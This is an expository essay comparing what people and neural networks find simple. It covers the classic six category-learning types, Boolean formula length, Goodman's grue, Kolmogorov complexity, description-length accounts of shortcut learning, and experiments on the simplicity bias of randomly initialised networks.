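# What people find simple and what neural networks find simple

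## Why many functions fit the data, and which ones people call simple

Simplicity bias is the tendency of a learner, human or machine, to settle on a simple rule when many rules fit the same examples. Researchers use it to explain why neural networks, the programs behind most of today's artificial intelligence, often handle new cases correctly even though their training examples are consistent with countless other answers. They also use it to explain failures, since a network may learn an unintended rule because it was simpler for the network than the intended one. Both explanations depend on what "simple" means, which can be defined exactly in several ways. It can refer to how quickly people learn a rule, the length of the shortest computer program that carries it out, how large the numbers inside a network must grow to compute it, or how soon a network learns it during training. These measures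 agree on many rules, but not all. The evidence about people is the oldest, and much of it comes from experiments small enough to check by hand.

### How a network learns from examples

A function assigns one output to every possible input. A neural network computes a function by sending numbers through layers of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a *weight*, adds up the products, applies a fixed curve to the sum and passes the result to the next layer. In *From simple to complex*, Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built a small network for an experiment comparing people with machines. Its three inputs, each 0 or 1, connect through 60 weights to a middle or "hidden" layer of 20 units. Another 20 weights connect that layer to one output, a number between 0 and 1 that represents the network's confidence in a "yes". With the same wiring, different weights make the network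 compute a different function.

The weights start out small and uninformative. Training adjusts them to reduce the *loss*, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the correct answers. Rubruck and colleagues used the squared difference. In *gradient descent*, a computer works out the slope for each weight, meaning whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It then moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process. *Backpropagation* computes all the slopes in one backward pass from the output to the inputs. Psychologists have long used "backpropagation network" to mean an ordinary network that learns this way.

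*Generalisation* is how well the trained network does on inputs not used in training. The loss measures performance only on the training examples, so a network can reach zero loss and still give any outputs on other inputs.

### How many functions remain

Many functions can fit the same labelled examples. Suppose a task has a yes-or-no answer that depends on 20 values, each 0 or 1. There are 2 to the power 20, or 1,048,576, possible inputs. If someone correctly labels 1,000 of them, the other 1,047,576 could each have either answer, so 2 to the power 1,047,576 functions fit all the labelled examples. That number has more than 315,000 digits. More labels reduce it, but two functions still fit even when only one input lacks a label.

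For any input outside the 1,000, exactly half of the fitting functions answer yes and half answer no. A learner with no preference among these functions could therefore predict nothing about new cases, however many examples it had seen. Philosophers call this problem the *underdetermination* of a theory by its evidence. A network with enough hidden units can represent all of the fitting functions, but a small network cannot, so the limits of a real network act as a kind of preference.

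A learner's *inductive bias* is whatever leads it to one function rather than another when both fit the training data. In a neural network, this bias can come from the architecture, the size of the initial weights, how gradient descent changes the weights, or how the inputs are encoded. A simplicity bias is an inductive bias towards functions that are simple by some stated measure. Claiming that a learner has a simplicity bias means little without stating the measure, because almost any function is simple by a measure designed to favour it.

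Designers usually have one function in mind, the *intended solution*. Suppose that in the 20-input task they want a yes whenever at least two of the first three inputs are 1. Suppose also that the twentieth input equals the right answer in all 1,000 examples, perhaps because whoever collected the data recorded the answer there by mistake. "Copy the twentieth input" then fits the data as well as the intended solution does. It is a *shortcut*, a rule that predicts the labels in training but fails when conditions change. An image classifier may similarly rely on the background of a photograph. Both functions have the same loss, and nothing in the data indicates which one the designers want. If training still finds the intended solution, the inductive bias must be the reason. People tend to expect this outcome when the intended solution seems simple and natural to them.

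### Six ways to sort eight objects

In 1961 the psychologists Roger Shepard, Carl Hovland and Herbert Jenkins published an experiment that is still the standard test. They used eight objects that varied in three features with two values each, for example shape (square or triangle), colour (black or white) and size (large or small). Four objects belonged to one category and four to the other, and learners had to find out which by guessing and seeing whether they were right. There are 70 ways to choose four objects out of eight, but many of them differ only in which feature plays which role or which value counts as positive. If those are treated as the same, six types remain (Vigo, 2009, *Categorical invariance and structural complexity in human concept learning*).

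Type I depends on one feature, with squares in one category and triangles in the other. Type II is the *exclusive-or* of two features. Black squares and white triangles form one category, and white squares and black triangles form the other. Size is irrelevant, and neither shape nor colour alone predicts the category. In Type IV, a majority vote, an object belongs to the category if it has at least two of the three properties "square", "black" and "small". In Type VI, an object belongs if it has an odd number of those properties. This is the *parity* function on three features, and exclusive-or is the same function on two.

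The remaining two types are single-feature rules with exceptions. In Type III, one feature determines which of the other features decides the category. For example, small objects might be sorted by colour and large ones by shape. Type V puts squares in one category and triangles in the other, except that the small white square and the small white triangle swap categories.

The original study had only 6 subjects. Nosofsky, Gluck and colleagues (1994), in *Comparing modes of rule-based classification learning*, repeated it with 120 students and found the same order of difficulty as in 1961. Each student worked on two of the six types, so each type had 40 learners. A learner finished after four error-free rounds through the eight objects (32 correct answers in a row) or stopped after 400 trials. Type I took 44 trials on average, so the error-free run began after about 12. Type II took 85.4.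 Types III, IV and V took between 121 and 134, with no significant differences among their error rates, and Type VI took more than 190. Only 6 of the 240 attempts failed, 4 of them on Type VI.

Many theories of learning assume that what someone learns about one object carries over to similar objects. In Type II, similar objects mostly belong to opposite categories, because changing either shape or colour moves an object into the other category. As Nosofsky and colleagues point out, a variety of models that relied on such carry-over, or on associating single features with categories, predicted that Type II would be harder than Types III, IV and V, but people found it easier. Strong performance on Type II has since been considered the hallmark of rule use in these tasks, according to *Pigeon category learning* (2019), which tested pigeons on the same six problems.

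### The length of the shortest rule

People may find Type II easy because its rule is short. *Minimization of Boolean complexity in human concept learning* (Feldman, 2000) made this idea precise by defining the *Boolean complexity* of a category as the number of times features are mentioned in the shortest formula that picks out its members using "and", "or" and "not". "Black and square, or black and not square" has four mentions, but it is equivalent to "black", so its complexity is 1. Listing the members of any of the six types takes 12 mentions, three features for each of four objects, and a type's complexity measures how far that list can be shortened.

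Exclusive-or does not depend on size, and it shrinks to "square and black, or not square and not black", which has four mentions. No formula is shorter, because being black counts in favour of membership if the object is a square and against it if the object is a triangle. Any formula must therefore contain both "black" and "not black", and the same holds for shape. Majority needs no negations, because each property only ever counts in favour. But it depends on all three features, and its shortest formula, "square and black, or small and either square or black", has five mentions.

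Feldman reported complexities of 1, 4, 6, 6, 6 and 10 for Types I to VI, which exactly matches their order of difficulty for people. He then extended the study from the six classic types to 41, with three or four features and between two and four members in the smaller group. Volunteers had a fixed time, 20 seconds for the classic types, to study drawings of "amoebas" whose nuclei varied in shape, size, shading and number. They then sorted all the drawings from memory. Accuracy fell as complexity rose. It also depended on whether the smaller or the larger group was labelled "examples", and the two factors together explained about half of the variance. *The logic of human learning* (Chater, 2000), a commentary on the result, treated Boolean complexity as a measure of how natural a concept is.

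The match did not last, because some of Feldman's formulas were not the shortest possible. Finding the shortest formula is computationally hard in general, and Feldman had used approximate methods. Vigo (2006), in *A Note on the Complexity of Boolean Concepts*, used a more thorough procedure and found shorter formulas for some of the classic types. By his later count, 9 of the 41 published values were too high. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird list the corrected lengths in *The acquisition of Boolean concepts* (2013), and the table shows them beside the human results.

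| Type | What decides membership | Length in Feldman | Corrected length in Goodwin and Johnson-Laird | Mean trials to learn in Nosofsky and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | One feature | 1 | 1 | 44.0 |
| II | Exclusive-or of two features | 4 | 4 | 85.4 |
| III | One feature selects which other feature counts | 6 | 4 | 121.6 |
| IV | Majority of three features | 6 | 5 | 127.0 |
| V | One feature, with one pair swapped | 6 | 6 | 133.8 |
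| VI | Parity of three features | 10 | 10 | more than 190 |

Type II's advantage over Type IV shrinks from two mentions to one. Its advantage over Type III disappears, even though people took about 36 trials longer to learn Type III. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird add that the labelling effect alone explained almost 20 per cent of the variance in Feldman's data, so formula length explained less than the headline figure suggests.

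Their other, deeper objection is that the formulas need not be limited to "and", "or" and "not". English has a phrase for exclusive-or ("one or the other but not both"), and a formula language could include it as a basic term. Type II would then need two mentions and Type VI three, while majority would still need five. The category that people find hardest would have a shorter formula than one they learn with moderate effort. Boolean complexity matches human difficulty tolerably well with one set of connectives and badly with another, and there is no logical reason to prefer either set.

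Goodwin and Johnson-Laird prefer a different measure, the number of separate cases a person has to keep in mind after dropping irrelevant features. Exclusive-or requires two cases and majority requires three. On Feldman's data, this count explains only 57 per cent of the variance in difficulty, though that is somewhat more than its rivals explain. It also describes something people might plausibly do, whereas hardly anyone minimises formulas in their head.

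### The same categories in a network

A single unit in a neural network can compute majority but not exclusive-or. If each property is coded as 1 when present and 0 when absent, a unit computes majority by giving all three properties a weight of 1 and answering yes when the sum exceeds 1.5. For exclusive-or, the unit would have to give shape a weight *u* and colour a weight *v*, and answer yes when the weighted sum exceeds a threshold *t*. It must answer no when both properties are absent, so *t* cannot be negative. It must answer yes when either property is present alone, so *u* and *v* must each exceed *t*. Their sum then exceeds 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the unit answers yes when both properties are present, where the right answer is no. To compute exclusive-or, a network needs hidden units that work together, and training has to find weights that make them do so.

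A flat cut through the cube of eight objects can separate the two categories of Type IV (majority) but not those of Type II (exclusive-or). The psychologist John Kruschke compared networks with people in the early 1990s. His *Human Category Learning* (1993) reports that a standard backpropagation network does not attend selectively to features as people do, and that it can be overly sensitive to whether a straight boundary divides the categories. Both tendencies should make Type IV easier for the network than Type II, which is the reverse of the human order. The network lacks the advantage that people gain on Type II by disregarding size, and its sensitivity to straight boundaries favours Type IV.

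Kruschke's remedy, described in *ALCOVE* (1990), is a model that stores every training example as a point in a space with one axis per feature, and classifies a new object by its similarity to the stored points. Each feature has an adjustable attention strength. When a feature's strength grows, the space stretches along that axis and objects that differ in the feature become less similar; when it falls to zero, the model ignores the feature. On exclusive-or, the model learns to ignore size, and it reproduces the order of difficulty that Shepard and his colleagues observed. Nosofsky and colleagues fitted four models to their participants' learning curves and found that ALCOVE did best overall. ALCOVE learns by gradient descent on squared error, as an ordinary network does. Only the wiring differs, and that changes which categories are easy to learn, so what is easy to learn by gradient descent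 depends on the network.

The well-known human advantage on Type II (exclusive-or) over Type IV (majority) depends on the conditions of learning. In eight experiments, Kurtz and colleagues (2013) found that it varied with factors such as whether the instructions direct people to look for a rule. Under some conditions the advantage vanished, and under others majority was easier. People also have a limited ability to ignore irrelevant features. *What does a dimension that predicts nothing do to human classification learning?* describes an experiment that added a fourth feature with four possible values and no bearing on the answer. People still learned Type I rapidly, but most of them struggled to make any progress on the other types. The human preference for exclusive-or seems to occur mainly when people are searching for a rule, have words for the features, and face few distractions.

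On other categories, people and networks look much alike. In the study that used the small network with 20 hidden units, Rubruck and colleagues had 87 people learn to tell "good" bees from "bad" ones by wing length, body pattern and number of legs. In every version of the task, a rule based on a single feature did better than chance but misclassified some bees. People went through all eight bees 48 times with feedback. They learned the bees that fit the single-feature rules faster than the others, and so did the network, averaged over 1,000 training runs.

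The study examined whole rules as well as single bees, using a measure from the theory of Boolean functions called *sensitivity*. A function's sensitivity at a given input is the number of features whose change would alter the answer. The researchers could read a network's function directly from its outputs. For people, they fitted a statistical model in which each person follows one decision rule for a while and then switches to another, and they inferred the current rule from the person's choices. During learning, both people and networks moved from less sensitive rules to more sensitive ones.

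In a final phase, each bee had one feature hidden and nobody received feedback. Twenty people had mastered a category that could be learned by starting with any of the three features. Those who had relied on a particular feature during learning also relied on it in this phase. For people, at least, the rules they learned first influenced what they did in situations that training had not covered.

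This is good evidence that both kinds of learner begin with single features, but the study left out exclusive-or, the case on which they are most likely to differ. The task could not include it because no single feature predicts exclusive-or better than chance. Sensitivity, the study's own measure, averages 2 over the eight objects for exclusive-or and 1.5 for majority, but the shortest formula for exclusive-or has length 4 and the shortest for majority has length 5. A learner that prefers low sensitivity should therefore find majority simpler, while one that prefers short formulas should find exclusive-or simpler. Both could still rely on single features early on, because single features are simplest on either measure.

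### Short in which vocabulary

The choice of features raises the same problem as the choice of connectives. We can replace colour with a new feature, "matched", which an object has if it is a black square or a white triangle. Shape, matching and size still identify every object, because shape and matching together determine colour. With these features, exclusive-or becomes the one-word rule "matched", while "black" becomes "square and matched, or not square and not matched", which has four mentions. Types I and II have swapped rule lengths, and nothing about the eight objects or their labels favours one list of features over the other.

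The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the general argument in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) with an invented colour word. An object is *grue* if someone examines it before some fixed future date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, and the two sentences are equally long, but they imply different colours for emeralds that nobody examines before that date.

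Whether "green" or "grue" has the simpler definition depends on which colour words are basic. "Grue" seems contrived to us because its definition mentions a date, while "green" needs none. Goodman showed that this can be reversed by defining a companion word. An object is *bleen* if someone examines it before the date and it is blue, or if nobody does and it is green. People who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as their basic colour words would have to mention the date to define "green". They would define it as grue if examined before the date, and bleen otherwise. The two pairs of words are symmetrical, so no count of words or symbols can favour green until someone has chosen which words are basic. Measures based on the shortest computer program require a similar choice, that of a reference machine.

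Goodman held that the prediction using "green" is more reasonable because people have long used that word in successful predictions, a status he called entrenchment. Others have replied that green is a more natural property than grue, whatever words people use. Either answer may be right. In both cases, the preference comes from favouring some concepts over others, and the length of a rule depends on which concepts are favoured.

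People can draw on far more than Boolean features when they form concepts. Goodman (the cognitive scientist Noah Goodman, not the philosopher), Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008) modelled concept learning as inference over the rules that a fixed "language of thought" can express, and the results of any such model depend on what the language contains. An experiment that Goodwin and Johnson-Laird describe suggests what people's own language contains. People had to work out how the positions of three switches controlled a light and then describe what they had found. Only 2 per cent of the descriptions were shortest Boolean formulas. People wrote that the light comes on when two switches are in the same position, or when enough switches point to the right. They found one category easy that every theory had rated as difficult, because they could describe the switches as "all on or all off", a rule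 that takes six mentions of the switches in Boolean terms. *Beyond Boolean logic* (2017) reports that people also learn categories, defined by relations between sets, that simple Boolean logic cannot express at all.

Everyday concepts assume much more about the world than abstract words such as "same" and "all" do. Someone who sees a switch in a scene has already divided the scene into objects that persist and move as wholes. Saying that the switch controls the light also assumes a cause. Goodwin and Johnson-Laird mention "elevator" and "steam engine" as concepts that probably depend on a mental simulation of how the thing works, and it is hard to explain either without saying what it is for. People can use objects, causes and purposes as single terms, without making a description longer.

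How strongly people prefer simple explanations can depend on how many hidden variables they assume are involved. *Paradoxical parsimony*, a study of how people choose among explanations, concluded from simulations that people should favour simpler explanations more as the number of hidden variables increases, and found the same pattern in human judgements.

This stock of concepts makes many intended solutions look simple. "Say yes if the picture shows a cow" is a short instruction to anyone who has the concept of a cow. But the network receives a grid of brightness values, and nobody has managed to write the rule in terms of those values.

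## Shortest programs and shortest descriptions of the data

A computer program can name an intermediate result and reuse it, which a formula limited to "and", "or" and "not" cannot do. A program can also count, loop and define any connective it needs. To compute the parity of 20 inputs, for instance, a program can add them up and check whether the total is odd, whereas the inputs must appear hundreds of times in such a formula. Program length therefore looks like a way to measure simplicity without favouring one small vocabulary. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin independently arrived at this measure in the 1960s, and several explanations of why neural networks generalise rely on it.

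### The length of the shortest program

The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string of bits is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes a fixed universal machine print the string and stop. A universal machine can run any program, as an ordinary computer with unlimited memory could. To apply the definition to a yes-or-no function, we list its answers for all inputs in a fixed order, writing 1 for yes and 0 for no. A function of 7 binary inputs becomes a string of 128 bits.

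No string is much more complex than its length, because a program can contain the string and print it. Bédard uses a counting argument in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) to show that very few strings are much simpler than their length. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits, but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᶜ programs shorter than *n* − *c* bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᶜ has a program that prints it and is more than *c* bits shorter, which is fewer than one in a million when *c* = 20. A function picked at random is therefore almost certain to be about as complex as its full list of answers.

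*Conditional complexity* is the length of the shortest program when the machine also receives some other object as input. It can be far lower than the unconditional complexity. A program that recognises cows from brightness values alone would be very long, but if the machine also receives a trained vision network with a unit that responds to cows, the program only has to identify that unit. The extra input never adds more than a constant to the length, because the program can ignore it.

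### The invariance theorem and its constant

The definition depends on the choice of machine or, equivalently, of programming language, but the *invariance theorem* limits how much this choice matters. For any two universal machines of the standard kind, there is a constant *b* such that every string's complexity on one machine is within *b* bits of its complexity on the other. To prove this for Python and LISP, we can turn any Python program into a LISP program by putting a Python interpreter, written in LISP, in front of it. The interpreter's length doesn't depend on the program, so the shortest LISP program for a string is longer than the shortest Python program by at most the length of the interpreter. A LISP interpreter written in Python gives the corresponding bound in the other direction.

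The constant matters a great deal when comparing the simplicity of two particular functions, although Bédard calls it irrelevant for strings that are long enough. Suppose that *b* is 2,000 and that, in one language, the shortest program for rule A is 300 bits long and the shortest for rule B is 400. In the other language, the shortest program could be any length up to 2,300 bits for A and up to 2,400 for B, so either rule could have the shorter one. The theorem guarantees that the order stays the same only when the gap exceeds 2*b*, here 4,000 bits, because one length could rise by *b* while the other falls by *b*.

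We can easily build a machine that reverses a ranking. We start with any universal machine and any rule B, and design a new machine that reads the first bit of its program. If the bit is 0, it prints B's list of answers and stops. If the bit is 1, it runs the rest of the program as the old machine would. The new machine is still universal, but B's shortest program is now one bit long, and every other rule's has grown by one bit. Giving B a one-bit program is like making "grue" a basic word, as Goodman's imaginary speakers did. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a similar construction that makes a string of zeros more complex than any other string of its length. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, adds that the difference between two machines can be any size for a single given sequence.

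Such machines are contrived. According to *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008), Kolmogorov expected the estimates from reasonable machines to differ by hundreds of bits, not by tens of thousands. But the best-known experiments on networks use functions with only 128 answers, so hundreds of bits would exceed any difference in complexity between them. The theorem does show, as Sterkenburg explains, that if we fix two machines and let a sequence grow without end, the difference between their complexities per symbol approaches zero. This doesn't help designers who want to know whether their intended solution is simpler than a shortcut, because they are comparing two particular functions.

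### Why nobody can compute it

No program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. The proof adapts a paradox about "the smallest number without a short description", a phrase that is itself a short description of that number. Suppose some program M could compute the complexity of any string. Another program could then use M to check all strings in order until it found one with a complexity above a million bits, and print it. Apart from M, this program needs only fixed instructions and the number one million, which takes about 40 bits to state. If M and the instructions take up 10,000 bits, a program of about 10,040 bits has printed a string that supposedly needs more than a million. If M is longer, replacing the million with a large enough number leads to the same contradiction, so M cannot exist.

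Trying all the short programs does not get around this, since some run forever and no general test can identify which. People can still find an upper limit on the shortest program's length. A compressed file together with its decompressor is a program for the original file, so the shortest program cannot be longer than the two combined, though it may be much shorter.

Researchers usually estimate the length of a string's shortest program with Lempel-Ziv compression, the family of methods behind ZIP files. The version they use to score functions reads a string from left to right and cuts it into pieces, each the shortest that has not occurred before. The score grows with the number of pieces, so repetitive strings score lower than random-looking ones. This method detects repetition but misses most other patterns. For example, the first million binary digits of pi score about as high as random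 digits, although a short program can print them. Compression also approximates program length less well for shorter strings, according to *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines* (2012).

### Describing the rule and the data together

Program length measures how simple a rule is, whether or not it fits the data. *Description length* combines simplicity and fit in one number. Suppose a sender has a set of inputs with their labels, and a receiver has only the inputs. The sender first transmits a model, a rule that gives a probability for each possible label, and then whatever else the receiver needs to recover the actual labels. Each label takes −log₂ *p* more bits, where *p* is the probability the model gives the correct label, so a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one quarter takes 2 bits, and near certainty takes almost none.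 The description length is the bits for the model plus the bits for the labels, and the best model is the one with the smallest total.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, used this principle to predict which features a trained network will rely on. Some of the cost of the labels is the same for every model, because not even the true probabilities would make noisy labels certain. Without that shared part, the quantity to minimise is

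total cost = model bits + *N* × excess bits per example

where *N* is the number of training examples, and the excess is the average number of bits per label beyond what the true probabilities would need. The model bits are a one-off cost, while the other term grows with the data. An accurate but complicated rule therefore becomes the cheapest only once there is enough data.

In an invented example, a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and wastes 0.35 bits per example. A robust rule, one that would keep working elsewhere, takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per example. A third rule, which uses every cue in the data, including accidental ones, takes 5,000 bits and wastes none.

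| Training examples | Shortcut | Robust rule | Rule using every cue | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 450 | 1,050 | 5,000 | Shortcut |
| 3,000 | 1,150 | 1,150 | 5,000 | Shortcut and robust rule tie |
| 20,000 | 7,100 | 2,000 | 5,000 | Robust rule |
| 80,000 | 28,100 | 5,000 | 5,000 | Robust rule and rule using every cue tie |
| 200,000 | 70,100 | 11,000 | 5,000 | Rule using every cue |

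A learner that minimises the total switches from the shortcut to the robust rule at 3,000 examples, where the 0.3 bits the robust rule saves on each example add up to the 900 extra bits it takes to describe. It abandons the robust rule at 80,000 examples, where the 0.05 bits the rule still wastes on each example add up to the 4,000-bit difference between the two models. Between those sizes, it generalises as its designers would want.

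The timing of the first switch depends on how often the shortcut fails in training. If the shortcut wasted 0.10 bits per example instead of 0.35, the switch to the robust rule would not happen until 18,000 examples. If the shortcut never failed, no amount of data would cause the switch, because the shortcut would have a shorter description and fit the data at least as well. The mistakenly recorded answer in the earlier 20-input task is such a shortcut as long as the recording error continues.

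### A test with coloured digits and watermarks

To test the prediction on real networks, Marty and colleagues built a task in which a network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was below 5. The digit's shape was the robust cue, which they could weaken by flipping some of the labels. They also coloured each digit red or green. In one environment the low digits were green and the high ones red, and in the other the colours were reversed. When 75 per cent of the images came from the first environment, colour alone gave the right answer 75 per cent of the time.

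The third cue was a watermark, a pattern of black and white pixels down the right edge of the image. Each environment had its own bank of random patterns. A network that memorised the patterns could tell which environment an image came from, and so which way round to read the colour. Combining the watermark and the colour in this way is an exclusive-or, the Type II category from the experiments on people. With 50 patterns per environment, the network had 100 to memorise. The researchers could make this cue more complex by adding patterns to the banks.

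The model bits were the hard part to measure, since nobody knows the shortest program for "reads the digit shape". Marty and colleagues estimated them by *prequential coding*, in which the sender transmits no model. Sender and receiver start with the same untrained network. After each label arrives, both train on all the labels so far and use the result to predict the next one. Early labels take more bits because the network predicts them badly. Marty and colleagues counted how many more bits the labels took than they would have taken under the final network, and used that total as the length of the final network's description. For example, if the first 200 labels take 1 bit each, the next 800 take 0.5, and all later ones take 0.1, the model's length is 200 × 0.9 + 800 × 0.4 = 500 bits. A model is simple on this measure if the network can learn it from few examples.

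Retraining after every label would take too long, so they retrained only at a series of growing dataset sizes. They did this separately for each cue, using images in which they had shuffled everything else. They used the estimated description lengths to calculate the dataset sizes at which a different model should give the shortest description of the data. They then trained fresh networks, with two hidden layers of 256 units, on different amounts of the full data. To find out which cue a network relied on, they shuffled one cue at a time across the test images and measured how far accuracy fell.

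In a version with no watermark and no flipped labels, networks trained on little data relied on colour, and those trained on more relied on digit shape. In another version, the two environments were equally common, so colour alone was useless, and 15 per cent of the labels were flipped. There, networks relied on digit shape most at intermediate amounts of data and switched to the watermark with more. When colour was less reliable, networks switched from colour to shape with less data. When the watermark bank was larger, they needed more data to switch from shape to the watermark. Across all configurations, the predicted and measured switching points had a correlation of 0.976. They were also close in value, so the predictions were not all wrong by the same factor. Real networks switched more gradually than the theory predicts, using both cues for a while, because the theory considered only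 models that use separate sets of cues.

This is strong evidence for the trade-off between a model's complexity and its fit, though only in small networks on an artificial task. It is weaker evidence about program length. The researchers measured each cue's complexity by how quickly the same kind of network learned it, so they predicted what a network does with several cues from what it does with each one alone. This prediction could have failed, because cues might interfere with one another during training. But the result does not explain why colour is simple for the network and digit shape is complex. The measured complexity would also change with the learner. As Marty and colleagues note, a network that has already trained on other data may need far fewer examples to learn a complex rule. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) describes the general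 difficulty that description length is universal in principle but hard to measure for the functions networks compute.

### Whether networks favour functions with short programs

Other researchers have scored functions without training a network. In *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018) took a network with 7 binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units and one output. They set its weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time. Some functions came up very often. If all 2¹²⁸ possible functions (about 3.4 × 10³⁸) were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. The maximum probability among functions with a given Lempel-Ziv score, calculated from a function's 128 answers, fell exponentially as the score rose.

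A theorem from the study of Kolmogorov complexity suggests why random weights tend to produce simple functions. Any recipe that turns random numbers into functions, such as a network with random weights, gives each function a probability *P*. We can list the functions and give shorter code words to the likelier ones, so that each function's code word has about log₂(1/*P*) bits. Together, the recipe and the code word form a program for the function. A network's wiring and the rule for drawing its weights take relatively few bits to state, so any function that random weights often produce must have a short program. A function with Kolmogorov complexity *K* has a probability of at most about 2⁻ᴷ times a constant. Valle Pérez and colleagues used a looser version of the theorem that allows computable scores in place of *K*.

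They then trained the network on half of the 128 inputs and tested it on the rest. They compared it with an unbiased learner that picks at random from all the functions that fit the training data, and so does no better than chance on new inputs. The network did far better than this learner when the target function was simple, but its advantage disappeared as the target approached maximum complexity.

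Because the bias was always present, some other property of the network might be responsible. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) therefore varied the bias. It used networks with 10 hidden layers of 40 units, with the hyperbolic tangent as the activation function, the fixed curve that each unit applies. When the random initial weights of such a network have a small spread, similar inputs stay similar from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. When the spread is large, small differences between inputs grow until the outputs are unrelated, which they call the chaotic regime. The paper compared spreads between 1 and 8. The bias towards low Lempel-Ziv scores weakened as the spread grew, and after training on 64 of the 128 inputs, the chaotic networks made many more errors on simple targets than the ordered ones. Both kinds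 did badly on very complex targets.

Even the chaotic networks were strongly biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that with a spread of 8, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times likelier than the average function. But this bias was too weak to offset the number of complex functions, which grows as 2ᴷ with complexity *K*. In the ordered networks, each function's probability fell with complexity about as fast as the number of functions grew, so random weights were about as likely to give a function of low complexity as one of high complexity. When a training set then ruled out most functions, simple ones that fitted it had a realistic chance of being found.

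The study also predicted the outcome of training from the untrained networks. Under Bayes' rule, the probability of a function after seeing the data is proportional to its probability beforehand multiplied by its probability of fitting the data. A function that is wrong on 10 per cent of all inputs has about a 0.1 per cent chance of fitting 64 random examples (0.9 to the power 64). The study estimated this chance of fitting the data for each level of complexity, using the five functions at that level with the fewest errors, and multiplied it by how often random weights produced that level. For three target functions and several sizes of training set, the predicted spread of complexities closely resembled the spread measured in 1,000 networks trained by a variant of gradient descent. In this setting at least, most of the bias was already present in the random weights before training.

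Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern on two standard sets of images, handwritten digits and small photographs. More chaotic networks generalised worse. They could not list every answer and compress the list for these images, so they measured how densely a network's decision boundaries are packed around the inputs. This measures smoothness and has no direct connection with programs. The evidence on the Boolean functions does not single out program length either, because Valle Pérez and colleagues found the same trend with several other measures, including the length of the shortest Boolean formula. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) summarises the wider literature as showing a sharp skew towards "structured, compressible, low-complexity" functions, but the experiments do not establish which of those properties matters.

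Language models show a similar tendency. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) generated number sequences from small expressions that combine the number 2 and the position in the sequence, *i*, using addition, multiplication and whole-number division. For instance, (2 + *i*) × *i* produces 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. They measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest expression that produces it, and compared this with the probability that OpenAI's GPT-3 assigned to the sequence. Probability fell exponentially with complexity, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probability than smaller ones did.

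GPT-3 could have learned this tendency from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues repeated the experiment with randomly initialized copies of the smaller GPT-2. They had each copy generate a sequence of 10 binary symbols and scored the sequence by the length of the shortest pattern that produces it by repetition. Low-complexity sequences were again exponentially more likely, and training on text strengthened the effect. This shows that untrained language models tend to generate repetitive sequences. Repetition is only one way a sequence can have a short program, and the experiment's score did not measure any other.

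### From compressible functions to the shortest program

Networks favour functions that compress well, and such functions have short programs, but this does not show that training finds the shortest program that fits the data. If training did find the shortest program, designers could predict how a network will generalise by working out which rule is shortest to program, and an intended solution that takes one line of code would have a good chance of being the one the network learns.

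The conclusion does not follow, because the theorem behind the findings sets an upper limit on the probability of complex functions but no lower limit on the probability of simple ones. A function that random weights often produce must have a short program, but random weights may almost never produce some functions that have short programs. The experiments are consistent with this. They show that most of the functions networks reach are simple, but networks could still miss most simple functions.

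Another difficulty is that "short description" can mean little unless the code is specified. Sterkenburg points out that every way of assigning probabilities corresponds to a way of assigning code lengths, with shorter codes for likelier outcomes, so any learner favours short descriptions in some code. The researchers discussed above avoided this problem by fixing the code beforehand, using Lempel-Ziv compression and simple expressions. Sterkenburg also doubts that simplicity explains even an ideal predictor's success. Such a predictor starts by giving some weight to every hypothesis a computer could state, then updates the weights on the data. Compared with any one hypothesis, it loses at most log₂(1/*w*) extra bits in total, where *w* is that hypothesis's starting weight, however long the data. This bound holds whether or not simpler hypotheses start with more weight. Giving short programs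 more weight is justified only if the functions people want learned tend to have short programs.

Loops are the clearest examples of computations that have short programs but are not simple for a feed-forward network. In such a network, signals pass once from input to output, so it carries out a fixed number of steps. A program that repeats an instruction a million times is barely longer than one that repeats it twice, because only the repetition count changes. The network needs a new layer for each repetition, and each layer has its own weights. Suppose that random weights make one layer carry out the instruction correctly with probability 2⁻⁵⁰. The probability that 1,000 layers in a row all do so is then 2⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. In the program, going from one repetition to 1,000 adds roughly 10 bits for the counter and a few for the loop.

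A network can find a faster way to compute the result of some loops, but nobody knows a faster way for others. One such loop squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by a large fixed number, and repeats this on the remainder a million times. Cryptographers use this calculation as a time lock because they know of no fast way to get the result without the factors of the fixed number. The program is short, but an ordinary feed-forward network would have no realistic chance of learning the function it computes.

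Goldblum and colleagues accept that transformers, the networks behind current language models, cannot implement many simple algorithms that would generalise well, because a transformer does a bounded amount of computation on each input. Writing out intermediate steps helps, since the model applies the same weights again for every word it produces, but the limited length of text it can take in still bounds the computation. A strong bias towards simple functions can also hinder transformers on functions they can represent. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) cites work in which this bias was so extreme that transformers failed to learn from certain noisy data.

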